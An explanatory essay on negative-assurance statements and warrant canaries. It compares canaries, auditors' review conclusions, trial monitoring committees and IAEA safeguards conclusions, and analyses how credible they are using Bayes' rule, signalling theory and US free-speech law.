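# Negative-assurance statements and warrant canaries: what bodies bound to secrecy can credibly say

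## What is a negative-assurance statement?

In a negative-assurance statement, a speaker reports that a named problem is absent, or that they did not find it, without disclosing the underlying material. Companies, auditors, medical committees and nuclear inspectors issue these statements, usually because a law, a contract or a professional rule stops them from publishing what they know. A panel that examined an AI developer's confidential safety material and reported to the public would face the same constraint.

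The warrant canary, the version most familiar to internet users, is a regularly published statement that the speaker has not received a secret legal order. The speaker withdraws the statement if one arrives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, collected examples in a guide last updated in April 2014. One is "Apple has never received an order under Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act", the provision behind the US government's bulk collection of call records. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which sickened from carbon monoxide before the miners did.

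Auditors use a similar form when they review a listed company's half-year accounts, which takes much less work than the annual audit and provides what is called limited assurance. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, gives the standard wording as "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to someone relying on the figures.

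In a clinical trial, the speaker is often a data monitoring committee (DMC), an independent group that sees the interim results broken down by treatment while the doctors, patients and sponsor do not. The committee advises the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial. It usually advises continuing. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, allows the whole report in that case to be as short as "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed."

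The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states keep nuclear material in peaceful use. The key phrase in its *Safeguards Statement for 2020* is "no indication of the diversion of declared nuclear material", where diversion means taking material out of peaceful use.

Any of these statements, issued in its usual wording and with no qualification, is a clean statement.

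### The working parts

All four examples have a speaker bound to secrecy, a named problem, a scope, a schedule, an audience, and a rule for what happens when the speaker can no longer make the statement. These parts differ a good deal between fields.

Auditors, committee members and inspectors accept a duty of confidence before they look at anything, and it covers whatever they find, good or bad. But a company with a canary is free to talk until it receives an order. In the United States the order is often a national security letter (NSL), an FBI demand for customer records that doesn't need a judge's prior approval. An NSL usually comes with a gag order, which forbids the company to disclose the letter or, often, even that it exists. EFF argues that canaries are legal because the gag applies only once the company has received the order, and no law forbids a company to list the orders it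 has not received. As of 2014, no court had ruled in a canary's favour.

A statement's scope is the problem, systems and period it covers. Apple's sentence covered one section of one statute. Tumblr's canary, in the same collection, denied receiving NSLs, foreign-intelligence orders or any other classified request for user information, so its readers learned much more. The DMC's sentence doesn't explicitly name a problem, so the reader has to infer it from the committee's job. The FDA says a committee watches for signs of harm, for evidence of benefit strong enough to end enrolment early, and for futility, meaning that the trial no longer has a reasonable chance of showing that the product works. "Continue as designed" means that none of these has gone far enough for the committee to act.

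Without a schedule, a reader cannot tell a missing statement from one that is not yet due. The IAEA reports every year, and a DMC reports after the meetings set out in its charter. Canary publishers' schedules have varied widely. EFF advised them to leave at least a few months between the period covered and the date of publication, so that a company with a new gag order would have time to go to court before the next statement was due. This delay means that readers get the warning months late.

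The statements also have different audiences. Anyone can read a canary. The IAEA reports to its Board of Governors, a body of member states, and publishes a summary. A DMC reports to the trial's sponsor, who decides whether to follow its advice and may pass the message on to the investigators and the ethics boards that oversee them.

The rule for failure may be explicit or understood. One canary publisher, Vilain, asked readers to "watch very closely for the removal of this sign". Another, Espionageapp.com, asked them to look for any change to the sentence and to check its digital signature. Most canary publishers have left the rule unspoken and trusted readers to know what a canary is. Inspectors can be more formal. On 29 January 2026, the IAEA wrote to Iran that without declarations, reports and access to the affected sites it "would not be able to conclude" that no diversion had occurred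 (IAEA, 2026). The agency was thus warning in advance that it might not be able to issue a clean statement, and explaining why, which a company under a gag order could not have done.

### Three distinctions

A company that publishes a canary reports on itself, while an auditor, a DMC or an inspectorate reports on something that other people run. A company generally knows whether an order has arrived, so a false canary usually means that the company lied or that the state forced it to make the statement. An honest inspector can still be wrong, because the inspected party hid the problem or the inspector looked in the wrong place. Readers of an outside body's statement therefore have to ask how much access it had and how independent it is. According to ICAEW, a half-year review ordinarily rests on questions put to management and on comparing the figures with what the previous year and the industry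 average would suggest, so it depends heavily on management's answers. (The auditor's knowledge from earlier full audits justifies these limited checks.) For trial committees, the FDA wants members who have no significant financial tie to the sponsor apart from their pay for serving, but it warns that too strict a test would exclude the researchers who know most about the field.

A speaker can claim that a problem is absent, or only that they did not find one. "Has never received an order" is a claim of absence, and a single order makes it false. "Nothing came to our attention" is true even if the accounts contain a serious error, as long as the auditor did not find it. After the fuller work they call reasonable assurance, accountants use the positive form, writing that "in our opinion" the figures are reasonably stated, though ICAEW notes that the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to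 zero. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* combines the two kinds of claim. The agency first records that it found no indication of diversion, and on that basis concludes that the material "remained in peaceful activities". The second claim is stronger, and how far the first supports it depends on the detection probability, the chance that the inspectors' checks would have found a diversion if there had been one.

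There are also two ways to give the warning. A canary publisher withdraws the sentence, and readers infer the order from its absence. Auditors, committees and inspectors more often change the wording. A DMC can recommend modifying the trial, pausing enrolment or ending the trial. The IAEA uses a graded set of standard phrases. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states. For 61 others with the same kind of agreements, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material or activities existed. Readers learn more from a changed statement than from a missing one, since the new wording can identify the part that failed.

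The lowest of these levels is no conclusion at all, which can mean very different things. In 2024 the IAEA drew no conclusion for 15 states that still had an old form of protocol, standardised in 1974 for countries with little or no nuclear material, because it no longer regards that text as a sound basis for one. This did not imply that those states had diverted material. The case of Iran is more serious. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna has noted "with grave concern" that the agency could draw no conclusion about previously declared material at key Iranian facilities, including the stockpile of highly enriched uranium. This is not a finding of diversion either, but it leaves open whether material has been diverted, which inspectors are supposed to establish.

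The table sets the four families side by side.

| Family | Who speaks | What binds them | What they deny | How often | What replaces the statement when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant canary | A company, about itself | A gag order, once a secret order arrives | Receipt of a secret legal order | Varies; often with a half-yearly transparency report | Usually nothing: the sentence disappears |
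| Auditor's review conclusion | The company's auditor | A professional duty of confidentiality to the client | Any sign of material misstatement that came to the auditor's attention | Half-yearly for listed companies' interim accounts | A qualified or adverse conclusion, or a refusal to give one |
| DMC recommendation | An independent committee, to the sponsor | The committee's charter and the rules protecting unblinded data | Grounds to stop or change the trial | After each scheduled interim review | Advice to modify, suspend or stop the trial |
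| Nuclear safeguards conclusion | The IAEA's Secretariat, about a state | Confidentiality terms in the safeguards agreement | Indications of diversion and, under wider agreements, of undeclared material or activities | Yearly | A narrower conclusion, a report of the concern, or no conclusion |

### Other ways to speak under secrecy

Full disclosure would give readers the most information, but in these settings it is either illegal or self-defeating. A company that publishes its NSL breaks the gag order. A sponsor who sees a trial's interim comparison may start to run the trial differently, so the FDA wants those results limited to the committee and the statisticians who prepare them.

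A redacted report is a compromise in which the speaker publishes a document with passages blacked out. The reader gets some of the original text and a rough idea of how much is missing. But the speaker has to admit that the document exists, which a gag order often forbids.

A third option is to report counts in broad bands. Under the US government's rules as they stood in 2014, a company could report the NSLs it had received in a six-month period in ranges of 1,000 starting at zero, so 654 letters became "0-999". If it combined them with orders from the foreign-intelligence court, it could use ranges of 250. AT&T reported 2,000 to 2,999 NSLs for the first half of 2013. Unlike a canary, which shows only whether a company has received any letters and is useless after the first, a band distinguishes a company with hundreds of letters from one with thousands. But the lowest band formally leaves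 open whether the company received any. EFF argued that the zero in that band is a fiction, because a company with no letters would have no duty to use the government's formula and could simply say so. The inference is reasonable, though it is weaker if a company always reports in bands, whatever the number. Apple used both methods, reporting 0 to 249 national security requests for the first half of 2013 and publishing a canary that ruled out one particular kind.

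The last alternative, "neither confirm nor deny", is meant to prevent the inference that a canary relies on. The ICO's *When to Refuse to Confirm or Deny Holding Information*, guidance from the UK regulator for freedom-of-information law, explains that a public authority may refuse to say even whether it holds the requested information, so that the refusal reveals nothing either way. In one of the ICO's cases, a member of the public asked the Greater London Authority whether the Mayor of London had an official car and what it cost. The authority refused to say whether it held the information. It said that either reply would help someone planning an attack to work out how the mayor travelled.

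A refusal to confirm or deny works only if the authority gives the same reply when it has nothing to hide. In a 2010 case about the Metropolitan Police, a tribunal explained that if an authority denies holding information in response to one request but declines to deny it in response to a later one, the second requester can "draw the obvious conclusion". A canary publisher deliberately sets up the same inference that the tribunal treated as a leak. A speaker therefore cannot easily switch from one form to the other. If a company publishes a canary for years and then announces that it will neither confirm nor deny, it has, as far as its readers can tell, withdrawn the canary.

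The two forms also differ in whether the speaker needs to check first. Under the ICO's guidance, an authority may refuse to confirm or deny without checking whether it holds the information, since its reply would be the same either way. A negative-assurance statement, however, provides no assurance unless the speaker has checked.

The ICO's guidance compares a request for all complaints about banks over six months with a request for complaints about one branch of one bank in the past month. An authority can usually admit to holding information covered by the broad request without harm, but the same admission under the narrow request may reveal the secret. Scope matters in the same way for a negative-assurance statement. When a speaker defines the problem more narrowly, readers can tell more exactly what has happened if the clean statement stops, and there is a stronger case that stopping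 it disclosed what the secrecy rule protects.

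## How much can a clean statement tell its reader?

A clean statement should make a reader think the named problem is less likely, though it can rarely rule the problem out. How much less likely depends on how likely the problem was beforehand, how good the checks were, and whether the speaker would have admitted to a problem. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these three factors.

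In words, the reader takes the chance that a problem exists and the statement comes out clean anyway, and divides it by the total chance of a clean statement. A problem and a clean statement can occur together because the checks missed the problem, or because the speaker found it and issued the usual wording regardless. Let p be the prior probability of a problem, meaning the reader's estimate before seeing the statement. Let d be the detection probability, and c the chance that the speaker issues a clean statement despite having found the problem. Then:

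P(problem | clean) = p(1 − d + dc) / [p(1 − d + dc) + (1 − p)]

The left-hand side is the probability of a problem given a clean statement. On the right, 1 − d accounts for problems that the checks miss, and dc accounts for those that the speaker conceals. The formula assumes that the checks never find a problem that doesn't exist, so a speaker with no problem always issues the clean statement.

The figures below are illustrative and don't describe any real speaker. The last three columns give the remaining chance of a problem after a clean statement.

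| Detection probability (d) | Chance of concealment (c) | Prior of 1% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 35% |

For a reader who trusts the speaker completely and initially thinks a problem is 10% likely, a clean statement lowers that probability to about 5.3% if the checks catch half of all problems, and to about 1.1% if they catch 90%. If the speaker with the 90% checks would conceal half of what they found, the probability falls only to about 5.8%, slightly higher than with the honest speaker's weaker checks. Doubts about a speaker's candour can therefore cancel the benefit of more thorough checks. This is because d and c matter only through d(1 − c), the chance that a real problem prevents a clean statement. That chance is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the thorough but less candid speaker,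 compared with 0.5 for the honest speaker with weaker checks.

The main reason for doubt depends on the speaker. With a warrant canary, d is close to 1, so the reader should worry about c. With an auditor's half-year review, the doubt is mostly about d. The reader's prior also matters. The same honest and thorough statement that lowers one reader's estimate from 10% to 1.1% lowers another's from 50% to 9.1%. A state's allies and critics can therefore both accept an inspector's clean statement and still reasonably disagree widely about how likely a violation is.

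### The rule of three

The formula above applies to a single problem that either exists or doesn't. Often a speaker has checked many items, such as patients, containers or transactions, and the reader wants to know how common the problem could still be. If n independent random checks find nothing, the reader can be 95% confident that the problem rate is no higher than about 3/n. With 300 clean checks, the upper bound is about 1%.

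If the true rate is r, the chance that n checks all come up clean is (1 − r)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting that chance at 5% and solving for r, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good for more than about 30 checks, but with only ten it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged their fellow surgeons to use the rule, some of whom were claiming no deaths or even no complications in their keyhole operations. They traced it to a 1983 paper in which the Canadian statistician Hanley asked whether everything is all right if nothing goes wrong. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out only complication rates above about 3%, which is not very reassuring when the complication is a severed bile duct.

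The rule assumes that each check would find the problem if it were there. If each has only a 50% chance of doing so, the bound doubles, and 300 clean checks rule out only rates above 2%. The rule also assumes that the speaker picks the items to check at random. If the inspected party chooses them, or knows in advance where the inspectors will go, a clean sample is weak evidence about the rest.

Statisticians disagree about how much to rely on the rule of three. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the rule's pessimism compounds when several of its bounds are combined. A reader who adds up the upper bounds for ten systems is assuming the near-worst case in all ten at once. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends a full Bayesian estimate that uses everything known beforehand, because it is "better to be candid than conservative".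 That seems right for a reader with good background knowledge, but a reader who would have to take the prior from the speaker is probably safer with the rule of three.

### Shared blind spots

Many negative-assurance statements come out on a schedule. Whether ten years of clean annual statements count as ten pieces of evidence depends on why the checks miss things.

Suppose the honest speaker has d = 0.9, the prior is 10%, and any problem was there from the start. One clean statement lowers the chance of a problem to 1.1%. If every later check has a fresh 90% chance of finding the problem, a second clean statement lowers it to 0.11% and a third to 0.011%. But if the checks miss one problem in ten because it sits somewhere the inspectors never look, later checks miss it too, and the chance is still 1.1% after twelve clean statements. If only half of the misses come from a permanent blind spot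 and the rest from bad luck, repetition helps a little, but the chance never falls below about 0.55%.

A long run of agreement can even reduce confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show this for police identity parades in *Too good to be true*. In the earlier experiments they draw on, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, if mistaken witnesses choose at random, an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then suppose that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that each witness in a biased parade picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness who agrees mainly makes it more likely that the parade is biased. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses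 who agree are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin condemned him.

Clean statements behave like this once we drop the assumption that there are no false findings. Suppose, again for illustration, that a working inspection system raises some query, however trivial, in 30% of months when nothing is seriously wrong, while a broken one never raises any. A reader who starts with a 1% chance that the system is broken should raise that to about 42% after twelve months without a query. An inspector with a few minor findings on record is therefore more believable than one with none.

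More checks of the same kind don't fix a blind spot, though a different method or a different team might. Gunn and colleagues note, however, that if the biased test can still partly tell the two cases apart, confidence dips and then recovers as results accumulate. Similarly, inspectors will learn something from many visits if they look in the problem area even rarely, but nothing if they never look there.

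### Why believe a speaker who cannot show the evidence?

Good checks help readers only if the speaker reports the results truthfully, and a speaker bound to secrecy can't prove that it has by producing the evidence. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that carry no direct penalty for the sender, whether true or false. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such messages carry information, using the example of a job applicant, Sally, and a firm, Rayco. Rayco has one demanding job and one undemanding job to fill, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low.

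Suppose Sally is happiest in the job that suits her ability. Then she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better, and she wants it whatever her ability. She would then claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco still thinks high and low ability equally likely, and its best choice is to give her the undemanding job. If Sally does have high ability, she misses out on the better-paid job because Rayco can't rely on what she says.

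A data monitoring committee's clean statement is fairly easy to believe, since its members mostly have nothing to gain from letting a harmful trial continue. A company's warrant canary is harder to believe, because the company wants its customers to keep trusting it whether or not it has received a secret order. If companies could lie without consequences, the canary would be worthless, and those that had received no orders would suffer for it.

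Most speakers' interests overlap only partly with their readers'. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who wants the receiver to act on roughly the right information but with a tilt in one direction. They found that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that signalling tells the receiver more as the two sides' interests come closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their corrigendum to the paper, repaired a faulty proof that such equilibria exist; the theorem itself was correct.)

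A simple version shows how coarse the reports become. Suppose the soundness of a company's systems can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with each value equally likely, and the speaker wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 above the truth. If both sides dislike errors in proportion to their square, the speaker can credibly send at most two different messages, one for soundness below 0.3 and one for everything above. Readers infer an average of 0.15 from the first and 0.65 from the second. A speaker at exactly 0.3 wants readers to believe 0.4, which is midway between those averages, and so is indifferent between the messages. Every speaker above 0.3 prefers the favourable message, which therefore covers both mediocre and excellent systems. If the speaker wants readers to believe a figure only 0.05 above the truth, three messages are possible and the top one starts at about 0.47. If the difference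 is 0.25 or more, the speaker's messages convey nothing about soundness.

Costly signalling offers a solution. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that a signal can separate good candidates from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and the other is worth 2, and a given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. That much education costs the productive workers 0.75 and the others 1.5, so the raise of 1 is worth it only for the productive workers. The employer is then right to expect more from educated workers, even though education here doesn't increase anyone's output.

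For a negative-assurance statement to be informative, making it falsely has to harm the speaker more than making it truthfully. An expensively printed report costs an honest speaker as much as a liar, so the expense doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Several things can make false statements more harmful to the speaker than true ones.

A legal penalty is the most direct way to deter false statements. Lying stops being worthwhile when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of exposure, exceeds the gain from being believed. If the chance of exposure is 5%, the penalty has to exceed twenty times the gain. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, added costs of this kind to Crawford and Sobel's model, with random tax audits as one example. As these costs rise, senders in the model come close to telling the truth, but some near the top of the scale still share the highest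 messages, however high the costs. A clean statement is usually the most favourable message a speaker can send, so even with stiff penalties readers should expect it to come from some speakers with small problems as well as those with none.

Later declassification raises the chance of exposure, since a false statement that looks safe today may be checked against the original documents in twenty years. This prospect deters institutions more than individuals, because the official who signs may have retired before the files open, and people tend to give a distant penalty less weight than an immediate gain.

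Reputation can also help make statements credible when a speaker issues many of them. Spence left it out of his model because job seekers enter the market too rarely to build one. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, found that people become credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, but that they can sometimes gain by using that credibility to deceive. The temptation is presumably greatest when the secret is largest, which is also when readers most need the statement to be true. A reputation for accuracy also requires that someone eventually learns whether the statements were accurate. If nobody could ever check them, twenty years of clean statements show only that the speaker issued them on time.

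Rivals and insiders can contradict a false statement. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between parties who can prove what they claim is generally not enough to bring out the truth when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the underlying condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one informed party must want it known. Secrecy can prevent contradiction even then, because the rival often has no access to the facts and the insider is under the same gag order as the speaker. Contradiction is a real threat only if someone who knows the facts can lawfully take them to a court, a regulator or the public.

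Two informed speakers can sometimes keep each other honest without any proof. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) describes a version in which both report at the same time and, if their reports don't match, the receiver takes an action that neither speaker likes. This works if the speakers' biases are small enough relative to the actions open to the receiver. Two inspectorates that examined the same material and reported separately would come close to this arrangement, provided they didn't agree on their wording beforehand.

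### Detail against secrecy

Publishing more often, like narrowing the scope, makes a clean statement more useful and its withdrawal more revealing. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company runs ten systems, each with 1,000 customers and a 0.1% chance per month of becoming the subject of a secret order. The company could publish one statement every December that no system received an order that year, or a separate statement for each system every month, 120 a year. Assume for now that the company is honest and omits a statement only when an order has arrived.

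While the statements stay clean, the monthly version is much more useful to a customer of system 4. At the end of November, the last yearly statement is eleven months old, and the chance that an order has reached system 4 since then is about 1.1%. On these assumptions, a monthly statement published that day reduces the chance to zero, and it rises only to 0.1% by the time the next one is due.

If an order arrives, readers can infer from the missing yearly statement that at least one of ten systems was affected in at least one of twelve months. A customer of system 4 should put the chance that it was their system at a little over 10%. Someone under investigation learns hardly anything more, because suspicion is spread over 10,000 customers and a whole year. If each system has its own monthly statement and the one for system 4 fails to appear in June, suspicion falls on 1,000 customers and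 a single month. The other 9,000 can relax, but a suspect who opened an account in May has good reason to destroy evidence, which the secrecy order was meant to prevent.

Detailed statements can leak information even when every one is clean. Suppose the statements instead report an inspector's search for hidden material. A person who has hidden some in system 4 learns from the next monthly statement that the search missed it, and can use the same hiding place again. If a single yearly statement covered all ten systems, that person may have to wait close to a year to find out.

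A monthly schedule is also harder to keep than a yearly one. If each statement has a 1% chance of going out late through a clerical slip, a yearly schedule produces a false alarm about once a century, while a monthly one has a 70% chance of producing at least one within a decade. After a few false alarms, readers will stop reacting to gaps.

A more detailed statement may also make the company less candid. Withdrawing it would reveal more, so the authorities are likely to press the company harder to keep publishing, and its lawyers will be more nervous about stopping. Narrower scope can therefore raise c in Bayes' rule. On the earlier figures, a detailed statement with d = 0.9 and c = 0.5 leaves a reader slightly worse off than a vague one with d = 0.5 from a speaker who would certainly stop.

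A speaker can reduce the trade-off by giving different readers different amounts of detail, as the IAEA does with its Board of Governors and the public. The public then has to trust that the better-informed readers would object if the summary were misleading. The delay that EFF advised for legal reasons would also help. If the company published six months late, a suspect would not learn of the June order until December, but neither would the customers of system 4.

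## How do warrant canaries work, and are they lawful?

A warrant canary depends on the difference between ordering people to keep quiet and ordering them to lie. Privacy activists were already arguing about that difference in October 1996 on the cypherpunks mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to protect privacy with cryptography. Bell (1996), in *Re: Put up or shut up*, imagined an internet provider that encrypted each customer's email as soon as it arrived and so had almost nothing to hand over. He then considered a government order to switch off the encryption and lie to customers about it. Bell thought that a provider arguably had to consent to a search but did not have to change its business to make the search more useful. He conceded that the question had probably never come up in court.

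### From library signs to signed statements

Bell was replying to Steven Schear, whom histories of the canary usually credit with proposing it on the same mailing list in October 2002. The idea reached a wider public that December, when a librarian, Jessamyn West, posted five "technically legal" signs for libraries to put up, including one announcing that the FBI had not been there. The 2001 USA Patriot Act let the FBI monitor what people did in libraries and barred librarians from warning them. West's premise, as reprinted in Scoop's *US Librarians Strike Back*, was that "it's only illegal to say they've been there if it's true".

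West later dated the signs to "2005 or so" in *The FBI, and whether they've been here or not*, then corrected this to 2002 after someone checked the Internet Archive. Boing Boing (2002) confirms the correction, since it linked to the signs on 17 December of that year. West also says she didn't think up the idea and only gave it some traction.

The first company to publish a canary was probably rsync.net, an American cloud-storage firm that began in 2006. A 2008 post on a Harvard blog, *secrecy and search and seizures*, describes the firm's signed notice and the news snippet that dated it. Just Security's *Twitter’s First Amendment Suit & the Warrant-Canary Question* (2014) traces the firm's canary back only to 2010.

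Some providers answered customers' questions instead of publishing a notice. Seth (2007), a contributor to a computer-security mailing list, recalled that customers of the internet provider Panix often asked its owner whether the FBI had installed Carnivore, its email-monitoring system, on the network, and he would answer "no". Seth thought this was safer than a web page, because a court might treat taking down a page as communication but could hardly treat a failure to answer a question that way.

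Canaries spread after June 2013, when newspapers published documents Edward Snowden had leaked about US National Security Agency surveillance. One slide named Google, Apple, Microsoft and other large companies as participants in the agency's PRISM programme, and the companies had to reassure their customers. That September the writer Cory Doctorow proposed an automated service that would prompt publishers for regular all-clear messages, and gnu-designs' *HOWTO* (2013) offered a short script for making a canary out of a news feed. Apple published its canary in November 2013, and Tumblr followed in February 2014. By 2015 there were enough canaries for EFF and several partners to open a tracking site, Canary Watch. They stopped updating it a year later, and EFF noted that the lack of a standard format had made it hard to monitor canaries automatically.

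### The parts of a well-built canary

Suppose a fictional company publishes this text on the first of each month:

> As of 1 June 2027, Example Ltd has never received a secret government order for customer data. We will publish the next statement by 1 July 2027. If we do not, readers should assume that this one is no longer true.

Underneath, the company adds the day's headlines and a digital signature covering the whole text.

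Small changes in a canary's wording can change what it covers. In the version that EFF quoted in 2014, rsync.net denied that anyone had served a warrant on the company, its principals or its employees. Its *Warrant Canary* for 9 November 2026 covers subpoenas as well as warrants and lists four locations, each marked "(none)", but it names only the company and its principals. A warrant served on an employee would therefore have made the old statement false but arguably leaves the new one true. The new format does allow rsync.net to add an ordinary warrant with no gag to the list and keep publishing, which a company could not do if its canary said it had never received a warrant.

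The date and the expiry date let readers recognise a lapse. A notice with neither can stay on a website for years after the company has stopped vouching for it. SpiderOak, another storage company, updated its canary every six months, while rsync.net updates its canary weekly. EFF advised leaving months between updates. A weekly canary warns readers much sooner, but the company may have only a few days to find a lawyer and a judge before it must publish, let the canary lapse or lie.

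The digital signature shows that the text came from someone who holds the company's private key, a secret number used for signing. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A hacker or government agency that took over the web server could delete the canary but couldn't forge a new one or alter the old wording without readers noticing. The check works only for readers who got the public key beforehand from somewhere they trust, because an intruder who controls the page could also replace a public key posted there.

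Recent headlines show that a statement wasn't signed far in advance. rsync.net's statement of 9 November 2026 includes three Reuters headlines and two basketball scores from the previous day, among them the 76ers' 127–121 win over the Bulls. Nobody could have known that score in October, so the company can't have signed a year's statements in advance and left a machine to post them. The hash of the latest Bitcoin block, a long string that nobody can predict, serves the same purpose. In Doctorow's design, the service would send the publisher a random number to sign and return. These methods prove that the publisher signed after a certain moment, but not how soon after. A company that missed its deadline on Monday could sign on Thursday with Monday's headlines, and only someone who had checked in between, or an independent archive, could show that the statement was late.

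The last part is a statement of what it means if the canary isn't renewed. rsync.net asks readers to take special note if the messages stop or disappear from the page. Without such an instruction, a company whose canary lapses can claim that the lapse meant nothing, and readers have little basis for disputing it.

None of these parts protects against coercion of the key holder, because a coerced signature is identical to a willing one. rsync.net admits, in a note that was on its page by 2008, that a signature stops outsiders from producing false declarations but does not stop them from using force to make rsync.net produce one. SpiderOak tried to make coercion harder by requiring signatures from three people in different places, so that an agency would have to find and compel all three. But this makes false alarms more likely. If each signer has a 1% chance of missing a deadline through illness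 or forgetfulness, a canary with three signers has nearly a 3% chance of lapsing each time.

If a program adds the date and headlines and also signs the canary, the canary will keep appearing until somebody remembers to switch the program off. Readers then learn only that the program is running. They can't tell whether a responsible person has checked the claim and still believes it.

A canary also can't cover orders that the publisher never sees. A commenter on West's blog described a library whose catalogue, lending system and email ran through a county-wide consortium, which had outsourced them to a software vendor and to Google. The FBI could serve its order on the consortium, the vendor or Google, and the library could honestly keep its sign posted. West replied that she didn't disagree. It is reasonable to assume that a company running its own servers would know of an order, but much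 less safe to assume this of a company that rents them.

### Compelled silence and compelled lies

In the United States, a gag order binds a company only once the company receives it, so the legal difficulty begins when the next statement is due. Publishing the usual statement would then mean lying to customers, but withholding it would let readers infer that the company had received an order.

Wexler (2014), in *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, argues that if the government tried to force a company to keep publishing a canary that had become false, courts should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American free-speech law. The government would have to show that it had a compelling interest and that forcing the lie was a narrowly tailored way to serve it. She reasons that, outside commercial speech, courts already apply this test when the government compels people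 to make true statements for the sake of the message, and that people compelled to make false statements should get at least as much protection. The government would be forcing publication because of what readers take the canary to mean, so it couldn't present the effect on speech as incidental.

The exception for commercial speech could matter, because a company publishes a canary partly to attract customers. American courts sometimes let the government make sellers give factual information, such as warnings on cigarette packs. But EFF pointed out that courts in these cases have tended to require that the information at least be true, and that no court had upheld compelled false speech. Just Security also cites a 2011 concurrence in which Robert Sack, a federal appeals judge, suggested that the limits on compelling speech might sometimes be stricter than the limits on forbidding it. Sack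 doubted that Galileo's case would be so infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, without making him declare that the sun does. He was writing only for himself, so his view doesn't bind other judges.

Wexler thinks the government would struggle most to show that forcing a publisher to maintain a false canary is narrowly tailored. By 2014 it was letting some companies report their orders in bands of 250, starting at zero, which suggests it could let a canary publisher replace "none" with "0–249" instead of making it lie. She acknowledges the likely reply that a company which had always reported "none" would reveal its first order by switching to a band. If a court accepted that the first order had to stay secret, the government might have no alternative to compelling the lie.

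Opponents of canaries can argue that stopping one is already a disclosure. The NSL statute, as Wexler quotes it, forbids a provider to "disclose to any person" that the FBI has sought or obtained records, and it doesn't mention speaking or writing. If a publisher has told readers in advance how to interpret silence, silence conveys the message as well as a sentence would. In *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, Schneier (2015) wrote that he never believed canaries would work, because courts generally aren't impressed by such tricks. He could easily imagine a secret warrant that also prohibited the recipient from triggering the canary. Moxie Marlinspike, creator of the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had consulted expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order.

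This objection seems strong as a reading of the word "disclose", and it gets stronger the more the canary tells readers. A precise scope, a firm expiry date and an explicit instruction to assume an order has arrived if the notice lapses all help the reader, but they would also help a prosecutor show that the company intended to reveal the order. A vague notice that the company has let lapse before is easier to defend but tells readers much less. Even if removal is a disclosure, it doesn't follow that a court may order the company to sign a false statement every week. The government could instead try to punish the removal afterwards. No court would then have ordered the company to lie, but the company would still have to choose between lying and prosecution.

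Wexler concedes a further limit to her argument. If courts struck down NSL gags as classic prior restraints (bans on speech before it happens), the question of false canaries would be moot. If they treated the gags as prior restraints but upheld them anyway, she writes, compelled false canaries "should likewise be permissible". Canaries would therefore help most if courts applied a weaker test to the gags, so that a stronger one could still protect companies from having to lie.

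### What American courts have decided

No American court has publicly ruled on whether the government can force a company to keep publishing a false canary, though courts have ruled several times on the gags themselves. In *Prior Restraints and Digital Surveillance*, Sumar (2018) regards *Doe v. Mukasey*, a 2008 decision by the federal appeals court that covers New York, as probably the most important of these rulings. The court found that the gag provisions as written violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, but it kept most of the statute by reading it narrowly. The government would have to show good reason to believe that disclosure would cause a harm related to terrorism or foreign intelligence. It would also have to tell each recipient that they could object, and go to court itself if they did.

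The judges in that case doubted that an NSL gag was a typical prior restraint, partly because it wasn't imposed on people who "customarily wish to exercise rights of free expression". The government similarly argued in later litigation that most recipients had no desire to speak. Canaries weaken that claim. A company that had published a statement about secret orders every week for years was plainly speaking on the subject before the government approached it, and the gag interrupts that speech. Wexler also notes that the 2008 procedure works only if few recipients object. In 2013 the FBI was issuing about sixty NSLs a day, and the system could become unworkable if most recipients wanted to speak and asked for a court hearing.

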